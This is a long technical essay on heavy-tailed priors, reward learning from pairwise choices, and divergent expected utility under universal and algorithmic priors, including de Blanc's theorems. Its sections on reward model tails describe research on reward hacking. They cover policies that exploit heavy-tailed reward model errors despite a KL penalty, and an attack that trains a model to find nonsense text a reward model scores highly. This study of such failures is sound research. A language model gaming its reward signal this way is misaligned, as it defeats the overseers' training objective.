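Ghosh and colleagues do not discuss reward learning, so applying their theorem to it is an inference from the shared model. Their theorem assumes an intercept, which Bradley–Terry comparisons normally lack. The proof that a solitary separator makes the mean undefined does not use the intercept, and the proof of the converse appears to need only small changes to work without it.

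A feature is a solitary separator if, across all comparisons, the chosen option never has less of it than the rejected option, or never has more. For example, if no one in the data ever picks the option that saves fewer lives, then under independent Cauchy priors the posterior mean of the weight on lives saved is infinite. People are likely to be this consistent about the things that matter most to them.

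Suppose someone once gives up a unit of feature j to gain a unit of feature k. This choice is evidence against a large weight on j, but weaker evidence than the contrary choices considered earlier, because the weight on k may also be very large. If the two weights have independent priors with tail index α, the chance that k's weight is at least w falls like w^(−α). The posterior for j's weight therefore has tail index 2α. Under a Cauchy prior, the index rises from 1 to 2, which makes the mean finite but leaves the variance infinite. If α is 1/2 or less, the mean is still infinite.

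More trades of j for k do not change this index. If people also sometimes trade k for j at the same rate, the two weights must be nearly equal. The tail index is then 2α + 1, and the mean is finite for every positive α. So a designer worried about the tail learns more from finding the rate at which people become indifferent between two goods than from repeatedly confirming that they prefer one.

### What no number of choices can settle

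People differ in how noisily they choose, so a fuller version of the model includes a noise level τ. The person picks A with probability σ(s·d/τ). Doubling both s and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so the choices give information only about the ratio s/τ. The usual formula implicitly sets τ to 1.

Someone who chooses carelessly about very important things produces the same record as someone who chooses carefully about unimportant things. In Baker's terms, an amplification with stakes k times higher fits the record exactly as well as the original theory if it is paired with k times as much noise. This ambiguity is harmless for a single reward function, but an agent comparing value hypotheses needs to know the scale.

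Suppose s and τ are independent, with tail indices α and γ. Even if the agent has seen enough choices to know s/τ exactly, the posterior for s still has tail index α + γ. If both indices are 1/2, the sum is 1, and the mean of s is infinite however many choices the agent has seen. With a half-Cauchy prior on each, the sum is 2 and the mean is finite. Fixing τ removes the difficulty, but its value is then assumed rather than learned from the choices.

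Choices also give no information about outcomes that nobody has compared. If none of the recorded choices affects insects, the weight on insect suffering does not enter the likelihood, and if its prior is independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. In Ghosh and colleagues' terms, a feature that is always zero is trivially a solitary separator. If the weight has a Cauchy prior and could be positive or negative, its expectation stays undefined.

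A prior that links the weights can help. For example, if an agent believes that the weight on insect suffering is some fraction of the weight on human suffering, choices about people would constrain both. The result then depends on the assumed link, which those choices do not test.

### The priors that reward learning uses

Designers mostly train reward models for language models on human choices of this kind. They collect pairs of responses, ask people which response in each pair is better, and train the reward model to score the preferred one higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

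The standard method for learning rewards from preference data puts no prior on their scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a Bradley–Terry model with unbounded scores, fitted by maximum likelihood. As in logistic regression, if the model can rank every pair in the data correctly, scaling up the scores always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no finite maximum. The scale of the scores then depends on when training stops and on any penalty the designer adds for large scores.

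This method also gives only one score for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two ways to add uncertainty. A designer can train several reward models and use the variance of their scores, or treat only a model's last layer as uncertain, which gives a normal posterior for each reward. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), reports that statisticians typically rely on asymptotic normality in classical Bradley–Terry settings, meaning that estimates follow a bell curve when there are enough data. All of these methods give each reward a finite mean.

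*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a Beta prior for the Bradley–Terry model. The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, so it suits the probability that one response beats another. If that probability has a Beta distribution, the corresponding difference in reward has exponential tails, so its mean is finite. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the hidden factors behind a response and the weights of the last layer as random. Multiplying two random quantities can thicken the tail, but the product still has a finite mean if the quantities are independent and each has a finite mean.

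The normal and Beta distributions would avoid the infinite mean of the half-Cauchy. But in these models they express uncertainty about the scores of particular responses, with the noise level fixed. An agent that weighs rival value hypotheses would need another prior on the hypotheses' relative scale, which these models do not supply.

### Heavy tails in trained reward models

Researchers have measured the tails of reward model scores, which describe how one fixed model's scores vary from response to response. This distribution is different from a prior on s, which describes an agent's uncertainty about how much a hypothesis matters. The scores can have a heavy tail when there is no uncertainty about scale, and the prior can have one even if every response gets a moderate score.

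The second tail matters because a reward model makes errors, and a language model that optimises the score may exploit them. Designers usually try to prevent this by penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence close to zero, while being no more useful than the original model.

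Suppose the original model's scores have a Pareto tail with α = 3, so that a score above a million has probability 10^(−18). Raising that probability to 1 in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, because the change affects so few responses. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t) of a score above t, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 100 nats. The Pareto distribution here has a finite mean, as the theorem assumes, so the failure requires a heavy tail but not an infinite expectation.

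Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The Hill estimator, a standard way of estimating 1/α from the largest values in a sample, gave about 0.20 in part of the range, which would imply a tail index of 5, but it fluctuated elsewhere.

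Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails, but noted that they had searched only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

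Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. In the light-tailed case, Kwa and colleagues prove that optimising the score under a weak enough KL penalty brings unlimited true utility, but they assume that the error is independent of the true utility. They think that reward models violate this assumption in practice. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show a related failure with normally distributed scores in a system that generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If correct answers score 2 points higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers have a standard deviation 0.5 larger, their formula puts the crossover at about e^8, or 3,000 answers, beyond which the highest score increasingly belongs to an incorrect answer.

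Later measurements mostly agree that ordinary reward scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tail closely follows a truncated normal distribution, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang, Li and colleagues write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data.

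To study heavy tails, the researchers had to create them by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of all responses, so data that record only which response people prefer, not how reliably they prefer it, fit the light-tailed and heavy-tailed scores equally well. Under optimisation with the transformed scores and a KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. In another experiment, they used the original scores and trained a language model to find nonsensical token sequences that a reward model scored highly. The upper tail of the scores grew heavier during this attack, so a light tail measured on ordinary responses may not stay light under optimisation.

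*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports a mixture of light and heavy tails across 500 prompts, but there a heavy tail means that many responses score close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the rewards are bounded, all expectations are finite.

Estimates of tail indices are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated ξ, which equals 1/α for a power-law tail, from toxicity scores rather than reward model scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The larger sample still gave values of ξ from about 0.9 to 1.2 for four language models, a range that includes 1, the point at which the mean of a power-law tail becomes infinite. But the toxicity scores were probabilities and could not exceed 1, so their mean had to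 be finite. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the estimates at a higher threshold were between −0.18 and 0, consistent with light tails.

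## Why complexity-weighted priors barely penalise huge magnitudes

In the priors considered so far, someone chose the tail, deliberately or not. An agent could instead weight each hypothesis by its simplicity and accept whatever tail results. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964 as a general method of prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend it as reconciling two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's prior keeps every theory but gives simpler ones more weight.

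Complexity-weighted priors cause trouble for expected utility because an enormous number can have a short description. A hypothesis with astronomical stakes may therefore be only slightly less probable under such a prior than a similar one with small stakes.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends. The sum of 2^(−length) over such a set of programs is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the numbers 2^(−K(x)) can serve as prior weights.

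The universal prior m(x) is the probability that the machine outputs x when coin flips supply the bits of its program. Each L-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−L), so short programs contribute most. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so an object with many long programs must also have a short one.

Some random programs never stop, so the weights m(x) add up to less than 1, which makes m a semimeasure. We can approximate m(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−L) whenever a program of length L outputs x. But we never know how close the approximation is, because a program that is still running might later output x. A function that a program can approximate from below is called lower semicomputable.

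The prior m is universal because it dominates every other lower semicomputable prior, meaning that for each such prior ν there is a positive constant c such that m(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every x. This holds because a random program may begin with instructions for sampling from ν. The constant c is roughly 2^(−K(ν)), which may be tiny but does not depend on x.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses two well-known objections to Solomonoff's prior, that it depends on the choice of universal machine and that it is uncomputable. The choice of machine doesn't affect whether an expectation exists, because switching machines changes m(x) by at most a constant factor, which cannot make a divergent sum converge.

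### Large numbers with short names

Most large numbers need long programs to specify them. A program that outputs a typical number n has to contain n's binary digits, which take about log n bits (logarithms in this section are base 2), and indicate how many digits there are. According to the lecture notes, K(n) is about log n + K(log n) for most n, with log n rounded down. A typical number near a million therefore takes at least 20 bits, and one near 10^100 takes more than 330.

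Suppose that an agent writes each number n in binary and also states how many digits it has, using log n + 2 log log n bits in total. Even if no number had a shorter description, the prior would have a very heavy tail. The prior weight of n would be proportional to 1/(n·(log n)²), so the probability of a number above t would fall only like 1/log t. This is slower than t^(−α) for any positive α, so the tail index would be 0.

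Some large numbers can be computed by programs much shorter than the numbers' written digits. Writing out 10^(10^100) takes more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a short program can compute it by exponentiating twice. Donald Knuth's arrow notation gives much larger examples. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so a↑↑b is a tower of exponents containing b copies of a, and 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s.

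A program for 3↑↑↑3 needs only a few nested loops and some small inputs. If it takes 1,000 bits, its prior weight is at least about 10^(−301). Multiplying 3↑↑↑3 by that weight still leaves a number larger than a power tower of 3s with one fewer 3.

The same mismatch affects utility functions. A program for c·U can consist of a program for U, a program for c and an instruction to multiply, so multiplying by c adds at most about K(c) bits. This multiplies the stakes by c and the prior weight by about 2^(−K(c)), so the weighted contribution changes by a factor of about c·2^(−K(c)). For a typical c, this factor is about 2^(−K(log c)), so the loss of probability more than cancels the increase in stakes. For numbers like 3↑↑↑3, the loss of probability is tiny compared with the increase in stakes, and the factor has no upper bound as c varies. Complexity therefore counts against Baker's amplifications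 of a moral theory, but only weakly when the multiplier has a short description.

### Two divergent sums

Let U be a computable utility function over possible universes, with no upper bound. For each n, we can write a program that goes through the possible universes in order until it finds one with utility above n², then outputs that universe. The search always ends because U is unbounded. The programs differ only in n, so their length is a constant plus at most log n + 2 log log n bits. The program for n therefore contributes at least a constant times

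n² · 1/(n·(log n)²) = n/(log n)²

to the expectation. These terms grow without limit, so their sum diverges. Replacing n² by 2^n or 3↑↑n would add only a fixed number of bits to the programs.

A real agent's observations rule out many universes, but *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft note by Kaarel Hänni, describes a family of universes that no observations can rule out. Hänni assumes that utility is proportional to the number of good lives. The program for each universe stores everything the agent has observed so far and reproduces it exactly. It then computes k↑↑↑k for some number k and simulates one long, happy human life that many times.

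The stored observations and the simulation take some huge but fixed number of bits, C. Specifying k takes about log k more, so the prior weight is about 2^(−C)/k. The expectation then includes the sum of

2^(−C) · (k↑↑↑k)/k

over all k, which diverges. (Making the description of k self-delimiting costs slightly more than log k bits, but this doesn't affect the result.)

The program needs to store the agent's observations only once. If they took 10^15 bits, the factor 2^(−C) would be about one divided by a number with 300 trillion digits. A tower of five 3s is far larger than that number, and k = 3 gives a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s. Further observations increase C but leave it finite. Since the program simulates the happy lives whatever the agent does, the positive part of the expectation is infinite for every action. A similar program that simulates miserable lives would make the negative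 part infinite too, so the expectation would be undefined.

Hänni's program computes k↑↑↑k in a workspace that is not part of the "real" universe, so that the computation itself has no moral value. He calls this a "potentially weird metaphysical claim", but thinks it is probably unnecessary, since computing a large number should not change a universe's value much. He also thinks the assumption about good lives is unnecessary if the program can search for universes with provably high utility, but the search might itself have to simulate universes that contain suffering. He leaves open whether a leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's probability in proportion to its stakes, would block the argument. Hänni presents his construction as an alternative to de Blanc's results, which rest on different assumptions.

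### Why taking logarithms does not help

An agent with a heavy-tailed prior might try to compress its utilities, for instance by valuing the logarithm of the stakes, ln s. Under any Pareto prior, ln s has a finite mean, so the agent's expected utility is finite.

Under the universal prior m, no computable compression of utility makes expected utility finite unless it makes utility bounded. Let f be a non-negative, lower semicomputable function, and suppose that the sum of m(x)·f(x) over all x is at most some whole number F.

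1. The function ν(x) = m(x)·f(x)/F is lower semicomputable and its sum is at most 1.
2. Since m dominates every such function, there is a constant c such that ν(x) ≤ c·m(x) for all x.
3. Dividing by m(x), which is never zero, gives f(x) ≤ c·F for all x.

So f is bounded. The absolute value of a computable utility function is computable, and therefore lower semicomputable, so such a function is integrable under m if and only if it is bounded.

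*Upper-semicomputable sumtests for lower semicomputable semimeasures* (Bauwens, 2013) states the result in terms of statistical tests called sumtests. A sumtest for a prior is a non-negative function whose expectation under that prior is at most 1. Bauwens notes that the constant function 1 is universal among the lower semicomputable sumtests for m, which means that each of them is bounded by some constant.

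His proof for a closely related prior shows more clearly why the expectation diverges. If f is unbounded, a program can search for an x with f(x) at least 2^k and output the first one it finds. The program needs only k as input, which takes about 2 log k bits, so this x contributes at least a constant times 2^k/k² to the expectation. These contributions grow without bound as k increases, so the sum cannot converge.

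Taking the logarithm of x doesn't make the expectation finite, because the numbers with n binary digits together have about the same prior weight as n itself. By a bound in the lecture notes, their total weight is at most a constant times m(n). It is also at least of that order, because they include 2^(n−1), which has a complexity of about K(n) bits. So the expectation of log x is, up to constant factors, the same divergent sum as the expectation of x, and taking another logarithm gives the same sum again.

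The following table compares three priors. In it, log* x is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm, starting from x, before the result is 1 or less. For example, log* of 2^65,536 is 5.

| Prior | Mean of x | Mean of log x | Mean of log log x | Mean of log* x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | infinite | finite | finite | finite |
| Weight proportional to 1/(n·(log n)²) | infinite | infinite | finite | finite |
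| Universal prior | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

### How slowly the universal prior's tail falls

The tail of m, meaning the total weight of all numbers above N, eventually exceeds every computable function that decreases to zero. Let g be such a function, and let n_k be the first number at which g is at most 4^(−k). A program can compute n_k from k alone, so m(n_k) is at least c/k² for some constant c > 0. If n_k ≤ N < n_(k+1), then g(N) is at most 4^(−k), but the tail of m includes n_(k+1), whose weight is at least c/(k+1)². For large k, this weight is much larger than 4^(−k).

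*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) similarly shows that the tails of any convergent computable series are at most a constant times the tails of m. The universal prior m is therefore at least as heavy-tailed, up to a constant, as any computable prior on whole numbers. This includes whole-number versions of the prior in which ln s has a Student-t distribution, whose tail is heavier than any power law.

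*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) uses BP′(n) for the smallest N such that the numbers above N have a combined weight below 2^(−n). *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) contrasts this with BP(n), the point beyond which each single number has a weight below 2^(−n). Both grow faster than any computable function. Andreev shows that BP′(n) is at most BP(n′) for some n′ that exceeds n by only slightly more than log n. So whenever the numbers above some N have a combined weight of at least 2^(−n), at least one of them has a program short enough to give it a weight of at least 2^(−n′).

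This is also a problem for an agent that plans to ignore the tail. To leave out less than 2^(−n) of the prior, its cap has to be at least BP′(n). No algorithm can produce a large enough cap for every n, because no computable function grows as fast as BP′.

A computable prior does not have this problem. Suppose that p is computable and its weights add up to 1. For each k, a program can then find a point beyond which less than 2^(−k) of the weight remains. Let f(x) be the number of these points below x. Then f is computable and unbounded, and its expectation is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior that Neth discusses could therefore give some unbounded utility functions a finite expectation, if their weights are normalised to add up to 1. But a good approximation would include many of the short programs for huge numbers, so f might have to grow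 extremely slowly.

### An unbounded function with a finite expectation

The theorem about m does not rule out every unbounded function. One exception comes from the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. His function is the largest number of marks that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with n states can print before it stops. Andreev uses B(n), the largest number that a program of at most n bits can output, where programs need not be self-delimiting. Like Radó's function, B outgrows every computable function.

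Let β(N) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a number at least as large as N. This length grows more slowly with N than any unbounded, non-decreasing computable function. If a 1,000-bit program outputs 3↑↑↑3, then β(3↑↑↑3) is at most 1,000.

To show that β has a finite expectation under m, we need to bound the weight above B(n). Andreev proves that BP′(n) is at most B(n + c) for some constant c. His algorithm approximates m from below and keeps a list of numbers. Whenever the weight found beyond the last number on the list exceeds 2^(−n), it adds a new number larger than any that has received weight so far. At least 2^(−n) of weight then lies between the previous entry and the new one, so the list has at most 2^n entries. The last entry is at least BP′(n), and an n-bit string giving its position is enough to identify it.

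The numbers above B(n + c) therefore have a total weight below 2^(−n). Since β(N) exceeds j exactly when N exceeds B(j), the expectation of β is the total weight above B(j), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …. The first c terms are at most 1 each, and the rest add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the expectation is at most c + 2.

β escapes the theorem because a program can approximate it only from above. Running more programs for longer may reveal a shorter way to reach N, but it can never establish that no shorter way exists. Bauwens calls tests of this kind upper semicomputable. He proves that for a string of L bits, such a test for m can be at most a constant times L·(log L)². It can be large only for "exotic" strings, which carry information about which programs halt.

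An agent could not compute β, and β would be a strange thing to value. Any fixed computable operation, such as replacing N by 10^N or N↑↑↑N, increases β by at most a constant, however large N is. Twenty bits of utility might separate a village from a civilisation, and the next twenty might correspond to a factor that no ordinary notation can express.

### From environments to value functions

In Hänni's construction, the large numbers are quantities in the world. If an agent is unsure what it should value, they can instead be values of the scale s in U = s·r. Suppose the agent gives each computable utility function U a prior weight of about 2^(−K(U)). For a fixed r, the weight of s·r is then at least a constant times m(s). If an action has a positive expected r, its score includes at least a constant times the sum of s·m(s), which diverges. A program for −s·r needs only an extra minus sign,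 so the negative part also diverges and the expectation is undefined.

This version needs fewer assumptions about the world. The content r can be bounded between 0 and 1, and the agent can know exactly what each action will do. The divergence comes entirely from multiplying r by huge numbers that have short descriptions.

Under a complexity-weighted prior, evidence about preferences leaves the mean reward infinite for any action that could lead to an outcome nobody has compared. As shown earlier, a single choice that goes against a hypothesis with fixed content r makes the posterior mean of its scale finite, whatever the prior. But a complexity-weighted prior also includes hypotheses that match r on every outcome people have compared and s·r on all the others. Listing the compared outcomes takes a fixed number of bits, as Hänni's stored observations do. The recorded choices are equally likely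 for every s, so they don't change the tail.

The argument assumes that s·r and r are different hypotheses, so the multiplier disappears if the agent first puts every utility function on a common scale. It also assumes that the prior gives s·r a weight of at least some constant times m(s). An agent that used complexity to weight the contents r but drew s from a separate distribution with a finite mean would avoid the divergence. An agent whose prior also penalised long running times, as speed priors do, might avoid it too.

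The programs must also be able to output arbitrarily large numbers. If they returned 64-bit floating-point numbers, no utility could exceed about 1.8 × 10^308, and every expectation would be finite. The agent could still be fanatical. A typical number around 10^308 takes 1,023 bits or more to specify, but a short program can compute 10^308 itself. If that program took 100 bits, using its output as a multiplier would increase a hypothesis's weighted contribution by a factor of about 2^923.

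Under a complexity-weighted prior, s is not independent of r. If it were, the infinite factor would be common to all hypotheses and therefore harmless, as before. Suppose the definition of r₁ contains a random 1,000-bit number q and the definition of r₂ does not. Multiplying r₁ by q then adds only a few bits, because the program can reuse q, but multiplying r₂ by q adds about 1,000. The relative weights of the two hypotheses therefore change with scale, and the infinite factors do not cancel.

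As with uncertainty about α, a small credence in the universal prior makes the expectation undefined. One in a billion is enough, even if the agent otherwise uses a prior under which every expectation is finite.

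## De Blanc's theorems on expected utility under algorithmic priors

The universal prior m makes expected utility diverge because it dominates every other lower semicomputable prior. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc showed that a much weaker assumption is enough. His theorem requires only that each computable hypothesis have a probability above some positive lower bound that a program can compute from the hypothesis's description. This bound can fall as steeply as any computable function, so the theorem also covers priors that penalise complexity far more than m does.

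### The 2007 theorem

De Blanc models the environment as a function on the natural numbers. The agent chooses a number a as its input, the environment f returns the number f(a), and the agent gets utility U(f(a)). The agent doesn't know f, but it has tried finitely many inputs and recorded the outputs. Number all possible programs 0, 1, 2, … in some standard order. The theorem makes three assumptions:

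1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that gives an output for every input and agrees with the recorded data.
2. There is a computable function b such that, whenever program n computes one of these functions, b(n) is positive and the agent gives that function a probability of at least b(n).
3. There is an unbounded computable function L such that |U(y)| ≥ |L(y)| for every output y.

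The expected utility of input a is the sum of P(f)·U(f(a)) over all the agent's hypotheses f. De Blanc proves that this sum fails to converge for every input the agent has not yet tried. (An input it has tried has a known output, and so a known utility.)

Under these assumptions about the prior, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. An unbounded one can serve as its own L, so its expected utilities diverge. Expected utilities are finite when the function is bounded, because a weighted average cannot exceed the bound.

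The theorem doesn't require the prior to be computable, and it allows an extreme penalty for complexity. In a second paper, de Blanc gives an example that assigns weight 2^(−i) to program i, discards the programs that fail to produce an output for some input, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. If the list runs from shorter to longer programs, a 1,000-bit program comes at around position 2^1000. Its weight is then about 2^(−2^1000), compared with about 2^(−1000) under a prior based on length. Even this penalty is negligible beside 3↑↑↑3, which a program of that length could compute.

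### Why the sum diverges

For an untried input a, B(j) is the largest number that any of the programs 0 to j outputs when given a, ignoring any that never finish. B is related to the Busy Beaver function. It ranks programs by their position in the list, whereas Andreev's version ranked them by length.

Every computable function falls below B infinitely often. Suppose instead that some computable function f were at least as large as B from some point on. Adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that exceeded B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so there is a program, with some number e, that ignores its input and outputs F(e). But B(e) is the largest output of any program up to e, including this one, so B(e) is at least F(e). This contradicts F exceeding B everywhere.

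The next step turns programs with large outputs into environments with large utilities. For each program n, de Blanc constructs a new program, numbered G(n), which works as follows:

- Given an input the agent has already tried, it returns the recorded output.
- Given any other input, it runs program n on a and waits for a result M. It then goes through y = 0, 1, 2, … until it finds a y with |L(y)| ≥ M, and returns that y.

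If program n finishes on a, then program G(n) gives an output for every input, because L is unbounded and so the search must succeed. G(n) also agrees with all the data. It is therefore one of the agent's hypotheses, and under it the utility of a has absolute value at least M.

The probabilities of these environments cannot fall fast enough to offset the growth in their utilities. Let q(j) be the largest value of 1/b(G(n)) for n from 0 to j, rounded up. Both b and G are computable, so q is too, and B(j) ≥ q(j) for infinitely many j. For any such j, let u be the program among the first j + 1 that outputs B(j). The environment that G(u) computes has a utility of absolute value at least B(j), and B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1/b(G(u)). Its probability is at least b(G(u)), so its term in the sum, probability times utility, has absolute value at least 1.

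B(j) grows without limit, so each environment can account for only finitely many of these terms. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 each in absolute value, so the series cannot converge in any order. Since 2^j·q(j) is also computable, the same argument shows that the term is even at least 2^j for infinitely many values of j.

The definition of q needs a small repair. The second assumption makes b positive only for programs that compute a genuine hypothesis. If program n never finishes on a, then G(n) doesn't compute one, so b(G(n)) might be zero or negative, and q couldn't use its reciprocal. But b takes rational values, so a program can check whether b(G(n)) is positive and skip n if it isn't. The repaired q is still computable, and it never skips the programs u used in the argument, because each of them finishes on a.

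A shorter proof avoids B. For each whole number m, there is a program that reproduces the recorded data and, for any other input, calculates b at its own number e. If b(e) is positive, the program returns the first y with |L(y)| ≥ m/b(e). Otherwise it returns 0. It gives an output for every input, so it counts as a hypothesis and b(e) must be positive. Its term in the sum then has absolute value at least b(e)·m/b(e) = m. The program is like a stranger in Pascal's mugging who knows the lowest credence his victim could give his story and sets the promised reward accordingly.

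### A proposed counterexample

*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to refute the theorem by constructing an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. It took U(y) = y and a sequence of hypotheses f₁, f₂, f₃, … with

fᵢ(a) = (2(1 − 1/2^a))^i

and gave fᵢ a probability of 3/4^i. These probabilities add up to 1. Since fᵢ(a) is always below 2^i, hypothesis i contributes less than 3/2^i to the expected utility, so the total is below 3 for every input.

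The arithmetic is correct, but the prior violates the first assumption. The poster assumed that the example could use any set of hypotheses, whereas de Blanc defines the set as all the computable functions that agree with the data. One reply described a function that matches f₄ on every input tried so far but behaves quite differently on the rest. Both functions fit every recorded observation, so an agent that includes f₄ among its hypotheses must also include the other function. The poster accepted this.

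Adding a few more functions would not have fixed the example, because no program can list all the hypotheses and nothing else, as another reply proved. Suppose a program could. Define a new function that agrees with the data and, on the nth untried input, returns 1 more than the nth function on the list does. This function is computable, so it is also a hypothesis, but it differs from every function on the list. Any family that a program can generate, including one given by a formula for fᵢ, therefore leaves out some computable function.

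Another suggestion in the thread was to keep all the hypotheses but divide each one's weight by the utility it predicts, so that hypothesis n gets about 2^(−n)/U. The products of probability and utility would then have a finite sum. But the second assumption requires b(n) to have a value for every program, including those that never finish. Those programs predict no utility to divide by, and no algorithm can identify all of them. A prior weighted this way can exist, but it has no computable lower limit b, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

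One commenter argued that de Blanc's result is easy to "oversell" because the divergence is an artifact of having to assign a number to each program before knowing whether it is a meaningful hypothesis. The shorter proof shows that the theorem does depend on this requirement, since its program has to calculate b at its own number. But the requirement is ordinary for the priors under discussion. Any prior that weights programs by their length meets it, because we can measure a program's length without running it.

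The theorem is compatible with the earlier result that every computable prior on whole numbers gives some unbounded function a finite expectation, because the prior over outputs in de Blanc's example is not computable. The weights 2^(−i) are easy to compute, but computing the probability of each output requires knowing which programs finish.

### Policies and sequences of perceptions

The 2007 model covers a single choice. In the 2009 paper, de Blanc extended the theorem to an agent that interacts with its environment indefinitely. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a perception, which may depend on all its actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. A policy and an environment together determine an infinite sequence of perceptions, and the utility function U assigns a real number to that sequence.

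The assumptions about the prior are nearly the same. Every computable environment has a positive probability with a computable lower bound. The agent may also assign some probability to uncomputable environments.

A program can read only a finite part of an infinite sequence, so the assumption about utility has to change. De Blanc calls U computably unbounded from above if some program can compute lower bounds on utility from finite strings of perceptions, and those bounds have no upper limit. Given a string, the program either runs forever or outputs a number no greater than the utility of every infinite sequence that begins with that string.

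For example, suppose that each perception is 0 or 1, and that U is the number of 0s before the first 1, or zero if no 1 ever appears. A string of a million 0s followed by a 1 guarantees a utility of a million, whatever comes later. So U is computably unbounded from above.

De Blanc proves that if U has this property, every policy's expected utility is either plus infinity or undefined, depending on whether the negative part also diverges. If U is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined. If U is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined for every policy. The example's utility function would be computably unbounded in both directions if the perception right after the first 1 determined whether the run of 0s counted as a gain or a loss.

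The proof follows the same plan, except that the search for high utility must not get stuck on a string for which the program never finishes. It therefore runs the program on all strings in parallel, a few steps at a time, until one of them guarantees enough utility. The corresponding environment produces that string and then repeats one fixed perception forever, ignoring the agent's actions. Every policy gets the same large utility in this environment, so the theorem covers all policies.

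### Why observations do not help

De Blanc builds each of these environments to reproduce everything the agent has already seen, so the data has probability 1 given any one of them. By Bayes' rule, each environment's posterior probability is then its prior divided by the overall probability of the data. That divisor is at most 1, so the posterior is at least as high as the prior.

Suppose the agent has seen a sequence of observations to which it had assigned a probability of one in a billion. An environment that reproduces them and then yields an enormous utility might have started with a probability of 10^(−20). After the observations, its probability rises to 10^(−11), because environments that predicted something else have been ruled out. If its term in the expected utility sum was at least 1 before the update, it is therefore still at least 1. De Blanc's argument applies after any finite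 number of observations, so waiting for more data doesn't make the expected utility well defined.

Observations can help if they limit the utility that is still possible. In the example with 0s and 1s, an agent that has seen 0, 0, 1 knows that its utility is 2, whatever happens next. The theorem does not apply to this agent, because it requires U to be computably unbounded on the sequences that continue what the agent has seen, and U is constant on those sequences. The theorem still applies to an agent that has seen a trillion 0s and no 1, because U is still computably unbounded on the sequences that could follow.

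### Agents with finitely many possible perceptions

De Blanc allows infinitely many different perceptions at each step, and the theorem's scope depends heavily on this assumption. A camera that sends a million bits per frame can send only finitely many different frames (2^1,000,000). For an agent with finitely many possible perceptions at each step, every computable utility function over perceptions is bounded.

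De Blanc counts U as computable if a program can read longer and longer initial parts of a sequence and output upper and lower bounds that converge on the sequence's utility. On each sequence, the two bounds must both be finite and within 1 of each other after some finite number of perceptions, and the program can stop at the first point where this happens. If there were infinitely many of these stopping points, there would be arbitrarily long strings that had not yet reached one. Since each step has finitely many possible perceptions, Kőnig's lemma would then imply that some infinite sequence never reaches one, which is impossible. So there are finitely many stopping points, and the lowest lower bound and highest upper bound among them hold for all sequences.

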